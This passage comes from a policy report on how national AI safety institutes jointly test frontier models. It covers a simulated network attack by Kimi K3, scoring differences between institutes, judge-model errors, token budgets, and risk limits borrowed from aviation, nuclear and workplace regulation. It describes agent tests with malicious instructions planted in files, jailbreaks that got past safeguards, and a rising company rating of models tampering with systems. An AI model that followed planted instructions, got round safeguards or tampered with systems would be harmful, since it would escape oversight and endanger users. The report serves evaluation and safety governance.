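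The other main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through. The attack has 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would.

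UK AISI and CAISI listed several reasons for caution besides the lack of defenders and alarms. They had built the network with a route for the attacker to find, which a real company would try not to do. They also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models drew on more tasks from more areas of hacking, so they gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. This makes the newest Chinese result on their chart of American and Chinese progress one of the least certain.

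Refusals probably had little effect on either side's results, because the US models' system-level safeguards were disabled and Kimi K3's offered little resistance. But an attacker using the public version of a US model would face its safeguards, and might get much less far than step 28.5. Kimi K3 has no such obstacle, and Moonshot later released its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps therefore probably overstates how much an attacker would gain by choosing a US model.

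### A working sequence for a joint test

*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers existing automated tests, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out how to build new tests, attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. The jailbreak tests of Claude and the simulated network used for Kimi K3 therefore fall outside its scope, though the Network thinks many of the guide's practices suit agents too.

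Although the Network did not write the guide for governments testing together, it suggests the following order for a joint test when combined with what the institutes have done so far:

1. Settle the purpose. Comparing several models and judging the danger of one of them call for different tests, so partners who want different things should find this out first.
2. State the claim to be tested. "The model is good at hacking" is too vague. "The model can break into a small, undefended company network without human help" tells the testers which tasks they need.
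3. Write the protocol. The Network advises testers to keep scoring criteria and graders the same throughout. Prompts and settings may vary between models if the aim is to find the most that each can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. Partners should also agree on which parts each of them may change.
4. Register the plan in advance. The Network describes this as documenting and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before setting up the model. In a joint test it would also make it harder for one partner to change the criteria after seeing how a company from its own country had done. The institutes mentioned no registered plan when they announced the Claude, o1 and Kimi K3 tests.
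5. Do a trial run. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five items for first experiments and 70–80% for improving prompts and settings. Testers should not look at the remaining 20–30% until the final run. They can also compare early scores with published ones, since a large difference may mean that they have a faulty copy of the model.
6. Do the main run, with several attempts at each item, and record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the version of the test code. If faults appear, testers may have to run it again, as US AISI and UK AISI did with o1.
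7. Exchange logs. The Network advises keeping complete logs of the model's work and of the judge model's grading. A partner needs both to tell whether a surprising score came from the model or from the way someone graded it.
8. Analyse the results. Testers should look for cheating, misunderstood instructions, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test. The partners could first do this separately, so that neither influences what the other notices. They also have to decide what the scores mean, and here the guide offers no help.
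9. Publish. Members of the Network agreed in UK AISI's February 2026 summary that testers should report each evaluation separately and explain how they elicited the model's abilities. Partners should decide beforehand what either may withhold, as UK AISI did with its biology findings, and whether to name who ran each test.

The first four steps don't require the model, so partners can finish them before a developer grants access and spend the few weeks or days before release on testing. They could also agree in advance on what to do if only one of them gets the model in time.

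## Why testers get different scores from one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. This was the Network's pilot exercise, meant to show how well the institutes' methods matched. They used public tests, which they accepted that strong models had probably mastered. Their technical staff met every week and kept notes on their settings, but their scores still differed by more than six points on school maths and more than nine on reading comprehension. The institutes closed most of the maths gap by correcting mistakes in their set-up. They couldn't do the same for reading, because each had chosen a different way of asking the questions.

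### A mistake and a choice of method

GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and had it write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences in scores to the limit on how much the model could write and to how their software extracted the final answer. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked as a failure. A model that reaches its limit halfway through a calculation never gives an answer, and software may not recognise an answer in an unexpected format. Singapore's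 corrected score was 96.2%.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore at first marked 10.1% of the answers wrong, but only 3.8% after debugging. About three in five of the original failures therefore came from the set-up, not the model's maths. The teams looked for a fault because their scores disagreed. If the same fault had affected all three institutes equally, they would have had no such warning, so partners should compare logs even when their scores match.

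In SQuAD2.0, the model gets a passage and a question, and sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gave. Singapore gave the model basic instructions and four examples. The UK gave it only basic instructions. The US also gave no examples, but it spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering.

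None of these choices is a mistake, and which score is most useful depends on what the testers want to know. The American score is probably the best of the three for finding out what the model can do when someone makes an effort, though it may be partly due to instructions that taught the model the format of the test. An ordinary user, who doesn't refine prompts for days, might get results closer to the British ones. The institutes looked at how the score varied across prompting strategies, which is more informative than the average of the three scores, 77.8, because that average doesn't correspond to any test that anyone ran.

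The Americans also ran MMMLU, a test of general knowledge, in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the examples of reasoning in the prompt were all in English, and members of the Network thought that examples in each language might help the model. The prompt might explain some of the gap between languages.

### What an error bar leaves out

The three institutes' SQuAD2.0 scores differ from their average by −0.3, −4.5 and +4.9 points, which gives a sample standard deviation of 4.7 points. That is 12 to 16 times as large as the error bars on the British and American scores, which are 0.4 and 0.3 points.

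Three scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. If institutes' scores followed a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 points, and even the low end is six times the larger error bar.

The institutes did not explain how they calculated the error bars, but a standard formula reproduces them. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, the formula gives 0.6 points for the British score and 0.5 for the American one. These error bars show how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. The three institutes used the same benchmark, so this uncertainty explains little or none of the difference between their scores.

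Laboratories that measure physical materials have separate terms for the relevant kinds of variation. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines two:

- **Repeatability** is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a method on identical items within a short time, with the same operator and equipment.
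- **Reproducibility** is how closely results agree when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, use the same method on identical items.

In the usual statistical model, the reproducibility variance is the variance within an institute plus the variance between institutes. A single institute can estimate only the first, however often it repeats the test, so its error bar understates how far another competent institute's score might be from its own.

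ISO's definition of reproducibility requires every laboratory to use the same method, so the 4.7-point standard deviation on SQuAD2.0, where the three prompts differed, is not strictly a measure of it. The maths scores on GSM8K come closer to meeting the definition. After debugging, the standard deviation of the three scores was about 0.9 points. Multiplying the standard deviation by 2.8 gives ISO's "reproducibility limit", the most that two laboratories' results should differ 95% of the time. For GSM8K this is about 2.4 points. The same calculation for SQuAD2.0 would give 13 points, so two institutes that each wrote their own prompt could differ by that much even if nothing had gone wrong. Both limits are rough, since ISO warns that the true percentage may be far from 95% with fewer than 30 laboratories.

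Each institute published only one final score. Each would have to run the common protocol several times to separate the two kinds of variation. The 2025 edition of the second part of the ISO standard describes such an experiment, in which every laboratory makes several independent measurements of the same sample.

Good reproducibility would not show that a score is right. ISO gives the example of a method for measuring sulphur that consistently fails to extract all of it. Every laboratory using it gets a result that is too low, though the results may agree closely. Similarly, institutes that all fail to bring out a model's full ability will get scores that are too low, even if the scores agree.

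### Judge models and disputes about harm

Testing became harder when the Network moved from asking models questions to testing agents. Nine members took part in its third exercise, in 2025, though the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were ordinary requests that needed care, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which included a password.

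The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or did it badly. Incompetence could make an agent look safer as well. The agents sometimes resisted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

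Singapore ran each agent only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, not counting any variation between runs. The larger agent's pass rates of 60% in English and 51% in French could therefore differ partly by chance. Repeating the runs would have been an easy way to measure how much the agents varied, although people would have had to grade the extra answers.

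Two judge models and people who knew each language graded the agents. The better judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was generally greater than in the Network's earlier language tests, probably because agents' actions are harder to grade than chat answers. A better procedure may also have contributed, since Singapore now kept the judge models' grades off the human graders' main sheet.

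The judge models were usually more lenient than people, but sometimes they were stricter. In Japanese, one judge model passed 58% of an agent's responses to openly malicious requests, while people passed 44%. When the malicious instruction came through a tool, the same judge passed 29%, while people passed 58%. These errors partly cancel out in an overall pass rate, which could look accurate even though many individual grades were wrong.

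Some disagreements came from clear errors, such as when the judge models treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others came from unclear rules. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, human graders failed it for complying in part, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished the task. People also disagreed with one another about what counts as harm, including whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. More grading would show how common such disputes are, but the partners would still have to agree on a definition or publish results under each one.

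Graders also differed in how readily they marked a task "not applicable", an option the judge models did not have. This may be one reason the larger agent's English pass rate was 57.1% in the Canadian team's analysis, 59.5% in the Korean team's and 60% in the French team's. On harmless English requests, the Australian team gave the smaller agent 12% and the Japanese team gave it 28%. There were 25 such tasks, so the two teams' totals differed by only four grades.

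France and South Korea also ran variations. Under the original instructions, the judge model had to identify the kind of task before grading it, although the testers already knew what kind it was. France dropped that step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had worked. The change was sensible, but France tried it on a different agent, so the trial does not show how much the new instructions affected the grades.

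South Korea tested the larger agent at eleven settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on pass rates. It also compared grades for the same tasks in English and Korean. The agent passed only in English in 50 cases and only in Korean in nine. A stricter Korean grader could produce this pattern, but the team also noticed that agents often acted without asking in Korean where they asked for confirmation in English. At least part of the difference therefore probably comes from the agents' behaviour.

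### Settings and faulty tasks

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges. They all started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each challenge and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes to the test setup had little effect. Rewording the instructions did not significantly affect overall success, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools. Without the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents usually ran Python from the command line instead, though they used many more tokens. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. The choice of challenges had by far the largest effect. One model solved about 68% of the easier set and about 10% of the harder one.

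Temperature affected only one of the two models. Its average score on the easier set fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, even though it tried a wider range of actions. The detailed analysis identifies the affected model as Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats that. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, since it includes the scores at each temperature. The other model ran with additional limits on randomness, which may be why temperature didn't affect it. Two institutes that agreed only on a temperature could therefore still run their tests with different amounts of randomness.

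Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Further attempts would have helped less than fixing the challenges, because repeating a faulty challenge only measures the wrong success rate more precisely. The instructions for one challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A search of the logs found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or a service that did not respond, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved the affected challenges in other ways, so the faults don't account for every failure.

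### One test, built twice

Singapore and South Korea then tried something closer to a test of reproducibility. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes 12 workplace scenarios, six designed by each country's institute. In one, an assistant has to send meeting notes to outsiders without revealing that its employer is thinking of suing them. Both institutes used the same three agents, judge model and grading criteria, and ran each scenario ten times per agent, but each built its own software to run the tests.

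The table shows how often each agent met every criterion for both doing the job correctly and protecting the data:

| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
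| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs in the table, the two scores are within five points of each other. This is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues' emphasis on how hard the scores were to reproduce. The exception is agent B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so something in the software probably caused it. The two set-ups differed in how the agent communicated with a simulated user, in some of the tools and in when a run was cut off.

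The software also changed which agent scored highest on correctness. On South Korea's scenarios, agent B met the most criteria with Singapore's software, and agent A met the most with South Korea's. Part of the difference may come from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. Singapore's software stopped 17 of its 180 runs of these scenarios at a limit, and the researchers left them out of the scores. South Korea's software stopped none. Counting the 17 runs as complete failures would lower agent C's correctness score from 89.7% to 79.0%, much closer to the 74.2% it got in South Korea. But it would also widen the gap between agent A's two scores from about four points to nine, so the missing runs can't explain all of the difference.

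The institutes had much less trouble with the judge model than the Network had in 2025. In a sample of a tenth of the runs, people agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. This is probably mainly because the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and made them factual where they could. For example, a grader had to check whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), not whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The partners still have to argue about harm, but they can do so when they write the criteria, before they know how any model has done.

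Some disagreements remained. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise reports of software faults and remove sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge model marked this as safe because nothing leaked. The human grader marked it "not applicable" because the agent had never handled the sensitive data. The number of "not applicable" criteria affects comparisons between the institutes. For agent C on South Korea's scenarios, 19.1% of the safety criteria were not applicable in South Korea's runs, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's, so the two safety scores rest on partly different evidence.

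### The computing budget

In the Network's 2025 exercise, doubling the token budget from 2.5 to 5 million made almost no difference to scores, but newer models make much better use of a larger budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) covers tests the institute ran with Irregular, an AI security company. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so repeating the test won't close the gap in scores between institutes with unequal budgets.

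The token budget can change how dangerous a model appears. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models by the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, this was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the previous year look about 60% faster. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated company network used to test Kimi K3, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

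The effect of a larger token budget varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, though the study used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

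Partners also have to agree on how a model may use its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, this added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when the testers told them whether each answer was correct. Two institutes could allow the same number of tokens and still get very different results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends that reports state the rules for stopping and for combining answers, and how the testers estimated uncertainty.

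Using the same token budget would remove one source of disagreement, but if that budget is too small, the institutes will agree on a score that is too low. UK AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. It therefore recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

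Cost is a fairly weak objection, at least for narrow cyber tasks. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. Longer tasks can cost far more, and the institute is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

### Which differences more testing can remove

Several of the checks below have published methods. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists 2025 work on reading agents' logs, running elicitation experiments and measuring how reliable judge models are.

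| Cause of different scores | How to detect it | Can more testing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in code or in reading answers | Exchange code and logs, even if the scores match | No. Someone has to fix the mistake |
| Different prompts or examples | Have each institute run the others' prompts | No. Partners must choose one method or report the range |
| Different computing budgets or rules on retries | Plot the score against the number of tokens, with the same rules | Partly. Larger budgets help until the curve flattens |
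| Chance variation between runs | Repeat the same test several times | Mostly. More runs shrink it |
| Too few tasks | Calculate the margin of error | Yes, if the new tasks are of the same kind. Repeating the old ones won't help |
| Faulty tasks | Read the logs of tasks that models keep failing | No. Testers must repair or drop the tasks |
| Different testing software | Run the same scenarios on both systems | No. More runs measure the gap but don't show which system is better |
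| Different treatment of unfinished or "not applicable" results | Recalculate the scores from the raw results under each rule | No. Partners need one rule |
| Errors by a judge model | Have people grade a sample without seeing its grades | No. Clearer criteria or a better judge model can reduce them |
| Different views of what counts as harm | Have several people grade the same answers independently | No. Partners must agree on a definition or report both results |

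## Turning "absolutely safe" into limits that can be tested

Suppose three institutes have fixed their code and agreed on what counts as harm. Each then makes 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help from the same model, and every attempt fails. They still can't tell a minister that the model is absolutely safe, because a model that gives dangerous help once in a million attempts would have a 97% chance of giving none in 30,000.

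### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in one trial, and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record lets testers rule out high rates. By convention, they rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

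(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

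Each of the three institutes can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 3,300 by itself. If they pool their trials, they can rule out anything above 1 in 10,000, a bound three times lower, without extra testing. But the bound never reaches zero, and halving it always takes twice as many trials. The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing every trial, not that there is a 95% chance the model is safe.

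Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects that have not yet appeared in any patient. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic 1983 warning against treating zero observed events as zero risk.

Passing a model only if it never fails can also reject models that are within the limit. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, passes such a test only about 22% of the time. If three institutes each ran the test on that system, there would be a 52% chance that their results disagreed, even if none of them made a mistake. If they instead pooled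 their 897 trials, they could accept up to three failures, still support the same claim, and have a single result.

### When institutes can't add their trials together

Pooling works only if the trials are independent and the model has the same chance of failing in each. The trials aren't independent if institutes share test items. If all three use the same 10,000 prompts, they learn little about how the model responds to any others. If the model also answers almost identically each time, their 30,000 trials provide about as much information as 10,000.

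A similar difficulty arises when developers report zero or near-zero rates of some dangerous result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several such reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Testers can't put these counts directly into the rule of three, and they can't calculate a bound from a reported 0% without the number of trials.

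The other condition fails when the institutes test in different settings. Suppose one institute tests in English, one in French and one in Korean, and the model fails only in Korean. The pooled bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to the average of the three languages, so the failure rate in Korean could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The Korean institute's own 10,000 trials would have given the same limit, so pooling adds no assurance for users in Korea.

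The rule also applies only to failures that turn up by chance, whereas an attacker looks for them. GPT-5.5, for example, might well have refused 30,000 malicious queries sent without the jailbreak that UK AISI found. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass its zero-failure test, which makes a pass less informative.

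*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that when an agent must get through several stages to do harm, a clean test record limits the risk of a whole campaign only if testers also make an assumption about what the attacker loses with each failure. An attacker who can retry from the last completed stage is more dangerous than one who has to start again each time.

Some failure rates are too low for any practical test to measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the point below which testers learn nothing useful about a given limit from a clean result, and finds that this point depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge model that also counts borderline answers will record more failures, possibly enough to measure. Testers could therefore learn more by counting near misses than by waiting for a disaster, although they would then have to argue about how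 the two are related.

### How other authorities dealt with "zero"

In 1958 the US Congress tried to write zero risk into law with the Delaney clause, under which no food additive could count as safe if it induced cancer in people or animals. Scientists had told Congress that they couldn't determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. Officials could apply the clause because it didn't require them to estimate how large the risk was. Once an appropriate test showed that an additive caused cancer, they had to ban it, whatever the dose.

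In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides it allowed in processed foods, such as raisins and tomato products, caused cancer. It kept allowing them, arguing that the risk was negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit overruled the agency because the law's wording left it no discretion. EPA had a decent argument that the law could ban one pesticide because it became concentrated during processing, while allowing a more dangerous one that did not. The court replied that only Congress could change the law.

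In June 1985, the Food and Drug Administration had also tried to replace "no risk" with "minimal risk", according to the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause in 1996, ending a zero-risk rule that had applied to them for 38 years (Cross 1997, *The Consequences of Consensus*).

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, gives these guidelines:

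| Risk | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Risk of death imposed on a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Either person's risk of death | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

People may tolerate a risk that falls between unacceptable and broadly acceptable for the sake of its benefits, but only if the company keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the test, which comes from a 1949 court case. A company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that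 could kill 150 people would not. HSE accepts that some people will still come to harm when a risk is ALARP.

These figures are partly political. The 50-death limit goes back to the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the risks just tolerable after improvements. HSE also admits that its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often matters more. Engineers can also misuse such figures, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

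The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a relative limit. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, reactors could add one death a year for every 2 million people. A similar limit applies to cancer. NRC staff later wrote that the policy was not a regulation, though it influenced many regulatory decisions. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990) records that the commissioners also hoped naming a "safe enough" level would improve public understanding and confidence.

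Aviation has the strictest of these limits, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and regulators assume about 100 such failure conditions, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. European guidance quoted by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, says failures this rare are not expected to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type.

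By the rule of three, confirming this limit through flight alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. Engineers calculate the probability instead, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* includes guidance on the calculation and on justifying its assumptions and data. They must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft to withstand the failure. AI testers can't yet use this method, because a language model can't be divided into components with known failure rates.

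### From a public demand to a required safeguard

An institute that wants to do the same for AI must turn a public demand into something it can measure. The example below concerns biological weapons. Its numbers are invented except where the text names a source.

| Step | Example | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Public demand | AI must never help anyone make a biological weapon | What counts as help, since a textbook also helps |
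| Unacceptable outcome | An attack that kills 1,000 people and would not have happened without the model | How many deaths to choose, and what the attackers could have done alone |
| Threat model (who could cause the harm, and how) | Small groups with some training in biology, using the public version for months | Whether to leave out governments, company insiders and thieves |
| Risk limit | 1 in 100,000 a year | Whose limit to borrow, and whether it covers one model or all of them |
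| Capability threshold | The model knows about as much practical laboratory biology as an expert | Whether such knowledge is what attackers lack |
| Test score | 70% on a test where experts score 80% | Which test to use, and how large a margin to leave |
| Required safeguard | It stops all but 1 in 1,000 of the groups that try | How many groups will try, and how hard |

The risk limit here scales HSE's 50-death criterion proportionally, so an accident 20 times as deadly must be 20 times as rare. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid outside major industrial sites, so a government would need its own reasons for using it. It would also have to decide how to divide the risk among models, because ten models that were each at the limit would bring the total to 1 in 10,000 a year.

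To work out from this limit how effective the safeguards must be, suppose ten groups a year seek the model's help, and unrestricted help would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The model would then add a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, which is 1,000 times the limit, so the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 1,000 groups. If 100 groups tried, the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 10,000. The institutes can't measure the number of groups by testing the model, so they would depend on intelligence agencies for that figure.

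A model without safeguards would stay within the limit only if it raised each group's chance of success by no more than one in a million. No experiment with human volunteers could detect such a small effect, so testers have to measure something else, such as performance on the multiple-choice biology test where GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly beat the experts. Setting the threshold ten points below the experts' score leaves some room for testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability. At that threshold, GPT-5.5 Pro would need the safeguards. But the link between 70% on a written test and a one-in-a-million change in the real world is based on expert opinion, and it's probably the weakest step in the argument.

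The safeguard must also pass a separate test. By the rule of three, showing that it stops all but 1 in 1,000 groups would take 3,000 independent attempts to defeat it, with no successes. Each attempt should resemble the work of a determined group, not a single prompt. If each took six hours, as UK AISI's successful attack on GPT-5.5 did, the test would require 18,000 hours of expert work.

Automated attackers could make this testing cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had finished building an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounties (paid public searches for jailbreaks). This is a demanding standard, but it compares one set of attackers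 with another and doesn't give a failure rate.

Testers must also check that the safeguard is on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic then downgraded its February verdict. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed the problem, because these exchanges never reached them.

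### How the EU and companies define acceptable risk

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers several of these steps in its safety and security chapter. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company also estimates the probability and severity of harm, though it may do so in words such as "moderate". It then adds a safety margin for things like weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around.

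A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. In its report to the European Commission's AI Office, it must justify its conclusion and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A description of those conditions would be useful in a joint test because other testers would know what to look for.

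The company itself chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must at least fix its criteria in advance, so that it can't relax them just before a launch. It can still revise them between launches if it records what changed and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions can be sensible when a company learns more about a risk, but a partner institute has to check which version a verdict refers to.

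Anthropic mostly expresses its conclusions in words. To assess whether its models might act against the company's intentions, it makes a series of claims, such as that strong hidden capabilities are "unlikely" and that expected harm from known problems is "low". METR, an outside evaluator, later reviewed this argument. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that in the same report, Anthropic cited recent incidents and raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". This shows that the company now considers the risk higher, but a government with a limit of 1 in 100,000 couldn't tell whether either rating met it. Two institutes could also both accept the word "low" while having very different probabilities in mind.

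Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines, including human performance. The NRC's goal for reactors is relative too, but the nuclear industry can't do much to change the rate of other accidents. AI companies can change their baseline if it includes models already on the market. Each new model might then add only a little risk over the one before, while the total risk keeps rising.

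Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described how its practices match the Code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Even if two companies follow the Code, their results may not be comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that their biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that the companies partly wrote. She proposes a public classification of the choices companies make, such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing. This would help institutes find the source of a disagreement, but they would still need a limit to test against.

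Two provisions of the Code allow for joint work, but neither obliges a company to accept a verdict from the Network. Companies must describe whether and how governments influence their decisions to proceed. When they list possible risks, they must also take account of relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the Code gives the Network, under its old name, as an example.

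### Risk limits or capability thresholds

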